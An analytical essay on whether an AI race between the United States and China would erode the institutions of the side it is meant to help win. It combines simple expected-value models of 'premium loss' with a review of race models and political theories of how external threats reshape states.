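# How an AI race changes the side it is meant to help win

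## The case for racing and the assumption it makes about the winner

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies try to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, and much of it discusses two future thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour racing usually have a preferred winner, a state, alliance or firm whose victory they think would be better for the world. The idea has reached official policy in the United States. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an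 AI race* recounts.

Critics of racing often warn that haste makes accidents and war more likely. Another worry is that racing could change the side that races. A government that treats AI as a matter of national survival may classify research, take over companies or disregard courts and legislatures, and fewer people may end up in charge. If such changes go far enough, the winner may no longer have the qualities that made people want it to win.

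### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made a widely read version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks such a lead might even let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

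In his view, China can compete because it builds power plants faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. A Chinese victory might also be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. A dictator with obedient robots, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would face neither danger.

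Aschenbrenner also rejects the obvious alternative, a treaty. If a few months' lead decides everything, each side has too much to gain by secretly breaking the agreement. He prefers a comfortable American lead, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months during the most dangerous period to check that its systems are safe. Once the outcome was clear, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous systems. This part of the argument assumes that the leader would be willing to use its lead for safety and to keep its side of the bargain.

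Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a global coalition of democracies to lead in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He proposes that the coalition share chips and chip-making equipment among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit more countries as they meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he had described the feedback loop that makes this urgent, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage may grow until nobody can catch up.

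In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, responded to the same concern by recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The name refers to the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb.

Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State who now directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford, made a shorter case in November 2025 on the Stanford Engineering podcast episode *The future of emerging technologies*. She places herself in the "run hard and run fast" camp. She accepts that there will be mistakes, but says, "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate. She predicts that China would hide them, as she says it did with COVID. Hearings and reporters expose a mistake, but her argument also depends on someone then correcting it by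 passing a law, winning a lawsuit or voting an official out. She also offers the argument as a reason for light regulation, which leaves Congress and the press with more of the work of catching and correcting mistakes.

Several proponents of these arguments stand to gain from them. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund soon after his essay appeared, and Transformer reports that the fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. These interests are a reason to look closely at the arguments' premises, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

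### The winner after the race

Stripped down, the case for racing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The preferred winner's institutions would produce a better future than the rival's.
2. Racing makes the preferred winner more likely to get there first.
3. Therefore racing makes the better future more likely.

The conclusion follows only if the preferred winner still has those institutions when it wins. Advocates describe the United States, or democracies in general, as they are now, but the winner would get superintelligence at the end of the race, after years of emergency measures, military contracts and fear of falling behind.

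Aschenbrenner prefers an American victory because he trusts "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". He does not base this preference on the claim that American values are better, because he says he does not know what the right values are. Yet he also wants the country to lock down its AI laboratories and have them work with the military and the intelligence agencies, and both steps would leave less room for open experiment and outside criticism. He concedes that anyone who controls superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. His argument works only if that tradition is fairly certain to hold.

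Amodei is more open about the danger. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to seize power with AI, and democracies with strong AI industries second. He points out that democratic safeguards have relied on governments needing many people to carry out their orders, and that AI tools need very few. He compares armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body, and proposes limits on what they may do with AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems have the maturity to handle such power.

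Politicians have mostly skipped this step. At a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members of both parties insisted that the United States must lead and an authoritarian power must not, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most of the talk took for granted that democracy against authoritarianism is what matters, though he found some of the questions excellent.

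### The value premium

The value premium is how much better someone expects the future to be if the preferred winner gets there first instead of its rival. A deeply flawed country can therefore have a large premium if its rival is much worse. If someone scores an American-led future at 70 out of 100 and a Chinese-led future at 40, the premium is 30. If racing changes the United States so much that its victory would be worth only 55, the premium falls by half, though an American victory is still the better outcome. Whether racing still makes sense in expected value then depends on how much it raises the odds of winning.

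Racing may change the rival too. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan had made things harder for people in China who argue for safety rules. If China becomes more reckless in response, the gap between an American win and a Chinese win may widen, but only because a Chinese win would be worse than before.

Most accounts trace the premium to a few traits. Elections let citizens remove leaders who fail or abuse their office. Courts can halt unlawful acts, and a free press can uncover them. Pluralism, the presence of many groups with different values and some power of their own, makes it hard for one faction to impose its plan on everyone. All of these help a society find out that it is wrong and change course. This openness to correction may matter most in the very long run, since people's moral beliefs have changed greatly over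 recent centuries and probably will again.

Estimates of the premium's size vary widely. The investor Marc Andreessen calls a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". Aschenbrenner thinks the race will decide whether freedom survives the next century. Some writers on the long-term future take a middle position. They think most people in a Chinese-led future might live fairly well, and that a regime secure in its power might even relax its controls, though historical dictatorships have rarely done so. But they think such a future would lack the free argument through which a society improves its morals, for instance in its treatment of animals or conscious machines.

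Others see little premium at all. Some doubt that a democracy would remain one if its leaders held superintelligence, because whoever was in office at the time could stay there. Those who expect AI to escape human control care less about who builds it than about whether anyone can stop in time, and a few suspect that a ruling party obsessed with keeping power would be quicker to stop. Some also doubt that China is running the same race. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, and no concerted government effort to centralize computing power. If China is aiming at something else, there is little reason to hurry even if the premium is large.

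### Five ways a race can change the winner

Five changes could reduce the premium.

- Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".
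- Secrecy means withholding knowledge of AI systems from people outside a small group. Aschenbrenner wants locked-down laboratories to keep out Chinese spies. The same locks would keep out most journalists, academics and independent safety researchers.
- Nationalization means the state taking ownership or effective control of AI development, in full or in part. A government could buy a controlling share of a leading AI company, for example. The federal investment in the chipmaker Intel, which Rice calls a fairly new concept for the country, is a much milder step that leaves AI developers in private hands. A centralized project, a single national or allied programme that replaces several competing developers, often appears in the same proposals, and Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will end up with one.
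- Checks and balances are the courts, legislatures, states, press and rival centres of power that can stop or expose those who govern. They weaken when a legislature drops a safeguard for fear of falling behind. In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The slogan shows that opponents used the race against the bill, though it cannot show how many legislators it persuaded.
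- Power concentration means that fewer people can make decisions that others cannot contest or reverse. Amodei's example is a drone army that one person or a handful could operate with no one else's cooperation.

These changes can happen separately. A company can guard its secrets closely while Congress and the courts keep all their powers, and a state can invest in a chipmaker without silencing anyone. Some of the changes also help a side win, since good security keeps a rival from stealing the lead. Rivalry also doesn't always push towards bigger and less accountable institutions. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden argued that the country should answer foreign monopolies with more competition at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cited that passage in 2023 to rebut industry lobbying.

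The preferred winner may also be a firm. Someone may hope that one AI company beats another because it tests its models more carefully, publishes its findings or has an independent body that can overrule its managers, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be. The same problem arises here, since a company that drops its precautions to keep up loses what set it apart. Firms also appeal to people's preference for their home country. In notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described American technology companies as a key asset for the country and warned that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". But preferring American democracy to the Chinese system doesn't give a voter any say over Facebook. Amodei cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases of companies that captured the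 state or acted like one, and he wants checks on companies as well as on governments.

### Three questions for judging a change

A country can grow more secretive or less free for many reasons. Assessing a claim that racing changed the winner therefore requires asking whether the change would have happened without the race, whether the decision-makers cited the race as their reason, and whether anyone can undo the change.

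Almost any decline in a democracy looks like evidence against racing until we know whether the race caused it. Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. If that erosion has other causes, the value premium is smaller from the start, and calling off the race would not restore it. Facebook, for example, would surely have opposed its own break-up even if China had no technology industry. A race can still speed up a change that was coming anyway, which may matter if superintelligence arrives before the change would otherwise have happened.

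The reasons officials and executives give are easier to check, but they have a motive to mention China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to hold China back, while officials under Trump have argued for spreading American hardware as widely as possible. A stated reason is therefore only partial evidence of a cause, and not mentioning the race proves little either, especially where decisions are secret.

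How easily a change can be undone depends largely on its form. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so measures of that kind can be reversed quickly. Emergency powers tend to last longer, and often shrink after the emergency without returning to their earlier level. Superintelligence could make the problem far worse if Aschenbrenner is right that it would let those in power remove every historical threat to their rule. A restriction that voters might otherwise have repealed within a decade could then become permanent because it was in force when superintelligence arrived. He also thinks a lead of only months might be decisive, which would leave little time for the next Congress or the next election to reverse anything.

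## How much change would cancel the case for racing

In the earlier example, racing cut the value of an American victory from 70 points to 55, which halved the premium. A short expected-value calculation shows how much racing has to raise the chance of winning to make up for that kind of loss. The calculation is only an illustration that doesn't come from a published model, and its numbers are not estimates.

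### The break-even loss

The calculation uses five quantities:

- w₀ is the preferred side's chance of winning if it doesn't race.
- w₁ is its chance of winning if it does.
- R is the value of a future in which the rival wins.
- P is the value premium, so a future in which the preferred side wins is worth R + P.
- d is the premium loss, the share of P that disappears because racing changed the preferred side.

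If the preferred side doesn't race, it could still build AI more slowly, under stricter safety rules or within an agreement with the rival, and it might build it first anyway.

Assume for now that racing has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. The expected value is then R + w₀P without racing and R + w₁(1 − d)P with it. R and P drop out of the comparison, and racing pays only if

w₁(1 − d) > w₀

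The break-even loss, the value of d at which racing stops paying, is therefore

d = 1 − w₀/w₁

If racing raises the preferred side's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the break-even loss is 1 − 60/80, or 25% of the premium on its victory. Suppose a rival victory is worth 40 points (R) and the premium is 60 (P), so victory for an unchanged preferred side is worth 100. The expected value is 76 without racing, and would be 88 with racing if racing didn't change the preferred side. If racing destroys a quarter of the premium, the preferred side's victory is worth 85, and the expected value is back at 76.

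The break-even loss is this small because racing reduces the value of every victory. Out of 100 such contests, the preferred side wins 80 if it races and 60 if it doesn't. Racing adds 20 victories, but it also makes the 60 that would have come anyway less valuable.

| Chance of winning without racing | Chance with racing | Victories added per 100 contests | Victories damaged per 100 contests | Break-even loss |
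|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| 85% | 95% | 10 | 95 | about 10.5% |

The side already ahead has the least room for change. If it has an 85% chance of winning without racing, it could not justify losing more than 15% of the premium, even if racing made victory certain. A race that halves the premium, as in the fall from 70 points to 55, must at least double the chance of winning to be worthwhile, which is impossible for a side that starts above 50%.

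Much therefore depends on w₀, the chance of winning without racing. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to cheat on any treaty, which suggests that a side that holds back will probably lose. People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all would put w₀ much higher and accept far less damage from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. If the rival speeds up just as much, racing may hardly improve the odds of winning, and almost any damage would then cancel the case for it.

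### Catastrophe and the size of the premium

Racing probably also makes a catastrophe more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would take time and money away from research on controlling AI and make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on that research. They also think a race could raise the risk of war, since each side might fear that the balance of power was about to shift.

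Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 points and has a probability of 5% without racing and 10% with it. The chances of winning now apply only to cases without a catastrophe. If R is 40, P is 60 and racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 80%, not racing is worth 95% of 76, or 72.2 points. Racing is worth 90% of 88, or 79.2 points, if the winner doesn't change. The break-even loss falls from 25% to about 16%.

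At higher estimates of the risk, racing can be the worse choice even if it doesn't change the side that races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers, and none from a pause. They warn that such studies involve a lot of uncertainty. With those risks and the same values for everything else, racing is worth 74.8 points and not racing 76 when d is zero.

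Once the risk of catastrophe differs, the value of a rival victory, R, also matters, because a catastrophe destroys the futures in which the rival wins too. Take the example with risks of 5% and 10%, where victory by an unchanged preferred winner is worth 100. If a rival victory is as bad as a catastrophe, so that R is 0, the break-even loss is about 21%. If R is 70, it is about 5%.

There are good reasons to put R well above zero. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) first treats defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, then calls this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) states a strong commitment to Western values. Drawing on years of running a game about an AI race, it concludes that a defeat in which Western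 countries kept their autonomy and values would be "a far better outcome" than a global catastrophe. Someone who expects a rival victory to end that autonomy would choose a lower R.

Superintelligence might also shrink the premium no matter who builds it, for example by letting any government that holds it stay in office forever. If it halves P to 30, a preferred winner unchanged by racing is worth 70, and the break-even loss falls further, to about 12%, because the reward for winning is half as large while the extra risk of catastrophe is the same. This reduction belongs in P because it would happen with or without a race. Only the additional damage from racing belongs in d, and counting the same damage in both would make racing look worse than it is.

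### When the rival gets worse too

Racing may also make a rival victory worse. Call the fall in its value e, measured as a share of P. If the risk of catastrophe is again equal, the break-even loss becomes

d = 1 − w₀/w₁ − e(1 − w₁)/w₁

The last term is the harm from a worse rival, which matters only when the rival wins. In the example where the chance of winning rises from 60% to 80%, an e of 20% lowers the break-even loss from 25% to 20%.

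Now suppose that d is also 20%. The value of a victory by the preferred side falls from 100 points to 88, and the value of a victory by the rival falls from 40 to 28. The gap is still 60, so someone comparing the two sides in the middle of the race would see the whole premium intact. But the expected value of racing is now 76, the same as not racing, because the drop in the value of both outcomes cancels the entire benefit of the better odds.

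Measuring the loss requires comparing each side with what it would have become without the race. Nobody can observe that alternative, but earlier policies and similar countries outside the race give some clues. If the damage is permanent, stopping will not recover it, and the present gap of 60 is the right premium for deciding what to do next. If stopping would undo some of the damage, the gap leaves out part of the case for stopping.

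### Erosion and seizures of power

A single figure for d can combine very different futures. Suppose racing brings a 10% chance that a leader or a small group uses AI to seize power, wiping out the whole premium. In the other 90% of cases, more secrecy and weaker oversight cost 5% of it. The expected loss is

d = 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 5% = 14.5%

That is just below the 16% break-even loss in the example with catastrophe risk, but above the 12% break-even loss if superintelligence halves the premium. The seizure of power is unlikely, but it accounts for more than two thirds of the expected loss.

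A seizure of power could also leave the country worse than its rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. If such a regime were worth 10 points and the rival 40, the seizure would destroy 150% of the premium. The expected loss would then be 19.5% of the premium, and racing would no longer be worthwhile in the example with catastrophe risk.

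Averaging is sound for anyone who cares only about expected value. The paper on hardware guarantees makes a similar point about its own model, in which a spread of good and bad outcomes can be turned into a single equivalent probability. But the two parts of d need different evidence. Erosion shows up in laws, budgets and court cases, while a seizure of power may give little warning, so a calm record is weaker evidence against one. A seizure of power may also last much longer, since voters can reverse erosion far more easily.

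### Replies from the case for racing

A damaged democracy may still be far better than its rival. At the break-even loss of 25%, the preferred side's victory is worth 85 points and the rival's 40, so there is strong reason to hope the preferred side wins. But a government deciding whether to race is choosing between a higher chance of the damaged victory and a lower chance of the undamaged one. The case for accepting the damage is strongest when holding back means almost certain defeat. If racing raises the chance of winning from 10% to 50%, it is worthwhile as long as it destroys less than 80% of the premium.

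The premium loss may also be close to zero, or even negative, because competition can improve the things people value. Car buyers pay extra for safety, for example, and manufacturers compete to offer it. A country might likewise respond to a rival by opening its economy or trying to show that its political system works better. If racing raised the value of the preferred side's victory by 10% of the premium, the expected value in the 60% to 80% example would be 92.8 points instead of 88. The formula can't settle whether rivalry usually improves or damages the states involved, which requires historical and statistical evidence.

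Falling behind may also damage a country. A government that sees its rival pulling ahead could panic and adopt the same secrecy and emergency powers later, under greater pressure. Let f be the share of the premium that disappears when the preferred side holds back and wins anyway. The break-even loss is then 1 − (w₀/w₁)(1 − f). If f is 10%, the break-even loss in the 60% to 80% example rises from 25% to 32.5%. Advocates of restraint should therefore compare a racing country with one that is under strain because it chose not to race.

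### What formal race models leave out

Researchers have modelled AI races for more than a decade, mostly to study safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential early paper, models several teams of differing skill, each choosing how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds the first AI. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

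A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity" towards each other, so enmity corresponds to P and 1 minus enmity corresponds to R. In one version, neither of the two teams knows its own skill or the other's, and precautions matter as much as skill. If enmity is 1, each team takes only half the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

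The model assumes that racing doesn't change the winner's character. Winning is worth 1 however hard a team has raced, and racing affects only the level of safety and who wins. If the teams noticed that racing was making victory worth less to them, they would have less reason to win. That would have the same effect as lower enmity, which makes the teams in this model more careful. A visible loss of premium might therefore slow a race, provided the people running it cared about the loss.

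Other models work differently but also take the prize as given. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds, and the fastest participant collects a benefit in each round and a much larger prize at the end. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the leader's payoff is calculated from the market value of AGI, the chance that AGI behaves as intended, the cost of a catastrophe and the investment needed, with no term for the leader's institutions.

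One reason for the gap is that most race models are about a state's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this from the moral case for racing, which depends on one side's victory being much better for the world. They suggest that someone might make the moral case because liberal democracies seem less likely to misuse overwhelming power. The moral case therefore has to account for changes in a state's character, which a model of self-interest can ignore because a state can want to win whatever it has become.

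In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman accept that an American-led world would be preferable "assuming the US maintains this character", and they count disruption of a state's internal politics among the reasons to prefer restraint. But their payoff table uses fixed values, 10 to each side for mutual restraint and 1 to each for a mutual race. It gives political damage no separate value, so readers can't use it to work out how much damage would change the decision.

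The model by Roussel and colleagues is easier to extend. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C, so W corresponds to P. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice for a state when

C ≥ W(1 − w₀/w₁)/(1 − s) − 1

where s is the chance that a state's own race stays safe, which they set at 85%. The expression 1 − w₀/w₁ is the break-even loss from the simple calculation. As in that calculation, the side in front has the most reason to hold back, because racing adds less to its chances.

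Roussel and colleagues' model has no term for damage to the winner, but adding one only replaces 1 − w₀/w₁ with 1 − w₀/w₁ − sd. Take two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. In the original model, pausing is better once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a premium loss of 10%, that threshold drops to about 1.0. So a fairly small change in the winner would make pausing reasonable for a government much less worried about catastrophe.

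Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argues that if intense competition pushes people to give up safety for performance, it can also push them to give up any other value that gets in the way. He calls this "value erosion". His examples from global economic competition are privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He doesn't model the effect or estimate how much would be lost. No well-known race model seems to let the winner's character depend on how it raced, though a less known one may exist.

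Such a model would also need to separate a state from the people who run it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as one rational actor, although a ruling party is also trying to stay in power. A party that gains from secrecy or emergency powers may not count them as a loss, and it could keep racing long after the country's citizens would want to stop.

Even decision-makers who count the loss might not stop racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, describes a model of competing AI firms by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. When a country's citizens lose their freedoms in a race, the harm depends less on what rivals do, because much of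 it comes from their own government's choices.

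## Theories of how outside threats reshape states

Formal race models mostly treat a country's institutions as fixed, but historians and political scientists have long studied how rivalry between countries changes how each is governed. Nearly all of their theories are about war, and most predict that danger concentrates power. One important theory predicts that danger can widen rights instead. The disagreement is largely about whether rulers need their people's cooperation, and a race to build AI may require much less of it than a world war did.

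### War and the shape of government

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the term "second image" for explanations that trace international events to politics inside states. Gourevitch (1978), in *The second image reversed*, collected arguments for the reverse, that international pressure shapes domestic politics. He compared war to a market because war punishes some ways of organizing a state and rewards others.

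His main example comes from the German historian Otto Hintze. The English Channel made invasion unlikely, so England could rely on a navy, which a king cannot easily use against his own subjects. Prussia sat on a plain with no natural borders. In the seventeenth century its ruler, the Great Elector, persuaded the Estates, an assembly dominated by nobles, to accept a standing army with its own funding and no oversight by representatives. England developed a constitutional government, while the Crown and the army came to dominate Prussia.

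A foreign threat can also shift power without any change to the army. Defence requires speed and secrecy, which representative assemblies are bad at, so decisions move to a king or president. Gourevitch notes that some American isolationists opposed foreign commitments for this reason. Leaders can also exploit a threat. Gourevitch writes that rivalry with the Soviet Union served to justify purges of leftists in American unions, universities, government and business in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

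A purge that uses a foreign rival as an excuse reduces freedom and, unlike secrecy that protects a lead, may not improve the chance of winning.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) traces the modern national state to several centuries of war among European rulers, few of whom planned to create it. They fought to hold off their competitors and paid for these wars by taxing their subjects and borrowing from merchants, which required officials, regular taxes and a thriving commercial class. They also disarmed the local lords who might rebel.

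Tilly compared governments to protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who "creates a threat and then charges for its reduction", and thought governments often did this by exaggerating or inventing foreign dangers. But he also thought popular resistance had forced rulers to accept limits on their power.

### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) imagined an extreme outcome, a world in which "the specialists on violence are the most powerful group in society". Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so he expected whole nations to become military enterprises that judged every policy by its effect on fighting strength. Workers can easily sabotage modern industry, so officers would have to learn management and propaganda as well as war. These officers would displace businessmen as the ruling group, abolish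 legislatures and rival parties, and replace elections with plebiscites that only let people show their support. Regular war scares would keep the public willing to go without consumer goods.

Lasswell expected danger and income to be shared more equally, because bombs threaten everyone and rulers would need high morale. But he thought the state would treat unskilled workers "with less consideration" as machines made their labour less valuable in both war and production. The exception would be states that relied on these workers as fighters, which would have to keep showing them respect.

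Harold Lasswell called a future of garrison states probable but not inevitable. The great powers had often given military leaders enormous authority in emergencies, but he didn't count those powers as garrison states, because the authority was temporary and the public had not come to accept it as normal.

### The ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that temporary authority can become normal. In his account, the American government grew suddenly in the world wars and the Great Depression and shrank when each crisis ended, but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and would reach 110 after a decade of ordinary growth. If a crisis pushes it to 160 and it falls back to 125 by the end of the decade, the ratchet effect is the 15 points between 110 and 125.

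Higgs distinguished between a government that spends more on its usual tasks and one that gains new authority. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes government bigger, while conscription gives it a new power over people's lives. He thought governments often prefer compulsion in a crisis because conscription and price controls hide much of a policy's cost, which taxes would show to voters.

The new powers then stay in place because agencies acquire clients who defend them, courts set precedents, officials get better at running the controls, and citizens notice that the disasters critics predicted did not happen. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent control, which dates from the Second World War.

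Spending figures fit the pattern less well. According to Econlib's *Government Spending*, a ratchet driven by wars cannot explain why American government spending was stable for a long period before 1929, or why it has grown steadily since 1953. But that criticism addresses a different theory, in which the ratchet applies to spending. Higgs's claim about authority could still hold, since a law such as rent control extends the government's authority at very little cost to the treasury.

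### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied how an issue becomes an emergency. The book is the main statement of the Copenhagen School, which treats security as a speech act, a statement that does something, as a promise does. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's later definition, in which a successful speech act leads a community to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object". The referent object is whatever is supposed to be in danger, such as a nation or its way of life.

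A securitizing actor, usually a political leader, claims that something, the "referent object", will not survive without urgent action. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as keeping a programme secret from the legislature. If the audience rejects it, the claim remains only a "securitizing move".

Claims of a threat are more persuasive when they include a point of no return and a way out, when the speaker has authority, and when the alleged threat resembles something people already fear, such as tanks on a border. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real. It doesn't explain why leaders make such claims, but Tilly and Gourevitch offer the motive that rulers can gain money and support from a foreign threat.

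### How threats can widen rights

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth (2017), in *Forged Through Fire*, make nearly the opposite argument. A government facing a dangerous enemy needs soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse, desert, strike or riot, so it has to offer them something in return. In a summary quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth write that governments "desperate for manpower" may have to give more attention to ordinary people.

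A ruler who needs only money can bargain with the rich, who mainly want their property protected. If the ruler also needs a mass army, the poor can bargain too. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017) describes the modern democratic republic as a possible product of wars that "required both manpower and money".

Several twentieth-century events fit this argument. In 1918, during the First World War, the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men, many of whom had lacked it, and to many women over 30. In 1941, while the United States was rearming, the Black union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defence industries. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

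Mass war could also redistribute money. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily when people thought doing so would make up for unequal sacrifice. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, it seemed fair to "conscript" wealth as well. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

There are important exceptions. NYU Law points out that the wars in Vietnam and Iraq continued despite widespread opposition among American voters and weakened trust in political institutions. Dobreva (2006) recounts in *"Second Image Reversed" Reexamined* that Prussia conscripted its men but kept an unequal voting system that favoured the landed nobility. A government that needs people's help can get it with force, pay or propaganda. Lasswell expected soldiers to receive respect, but that respect did not include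 a vote.

### Whose cooperation rulers need

Both sets of theories make sense if rulers bargain with the people whose cooperation they need. Prussia's ruler needed the nobles, so in 1653 he gave them control over the countryside in exchange for control over taxation, which he used to expand the army. The peasants had little to bargain with and gained nothing.

| What the rivalry requires | Whose refusal would hurt the government | Likely result |
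|---|---|---|
| A mass army and broad taxation | Soldiers, workers and taxpayers | Pressure for wider voting rights and taxes on the rich |
| A navy that Parliament pays for | Merchants and landowners | Limits on the Crown, but few votes for the poor |
| A standing army with its own funding | Nobles who serve as officers | A strong Crown and privileges for nobles |
| AI development by a small, secretive and expensive workforce | Researchers, chipmakers and investors | More power for the executive and AI companies |

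England's navy used a lot of capital and far fewer men than a continental army, yet it was compatible with constitutional government, which is an encouraging precedent for AI. But Parliament controlled much of the navy's money, and ships were of little use for controlling people on land. AI can monitor a country's own citizens as easily as it can monitor foreign armies, and a company can fund its development from profits and private investment without a legislature's approval. If AI also replaces soldiers and officials, rulers will need the cooperation of even fewer people.

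### Predictions for an AI race

Some theories about war apply to AI better than others. The changes Hintze describes took centuries of invasion and military reform, which is too slow for a race that might last a few years. Gourevitch's point about speed and secrecy applies much sooner. It implies that a president or party leadership will take decisions away from legislatures, especially in a country that believes it is falling behind.

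On Tilly's account, governments will bargain with whoever has capital and chips. He drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane, who noticed that merchants can profit from having an efficient protector. If one merchant pays 10 pounds in taxes for safe access to world markets and foreign rivals pay 15, the merchant gains 5 pounds, which Lane called a protection rent. Banning foreign AI models could give domestic companies a similar advantage, and with it a reason to keep the foreign threat in the news.

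In Lasswell's garrison state, the specialists on violence would now include AI engineers and intelligence officials. The forces he expected to equalize incomes and respect would be much weaker, because winning would not depend on the morale of millions of soldiers and factory workers.

If Higgs is right, governments will favour measures whose costs are hard to see. Instead of raising taxes, a government might exempt data centres from local rules or order companies to reserve computing power for the state. Higgs expected a government's powers to shrink only after a crisis ended, and an AI race may have no clear end. A country that wins may think it has to protect its lead, and one that loses may think it has to catch up, so those powers might never start to shrink.

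Securitization theory predicts that secrecy will shrink the audience an official has to persuade. If only a few members of Congress may see the evidence, they are that audience, and everyone else learns about the measures later or not at all.

The case that war leads to wider rights looks weak when states need fewer citizens to fight. In a Wall Street Journal review of *Forged Through Fire*, the law professor Brooks noted that drones, surveillance technology and cyber-warfare let states pursue the traditional aims of war while mobilizing far fewer citizens. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth ask what could stabilize democracy "when armies no longer need flesh and blood".

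AI developers still need some workers, who may use their position to demand limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew its contract. But workers with this leverage are a small, well-paid group whose interests may differ from the public's, and other companies were willing to do the work.

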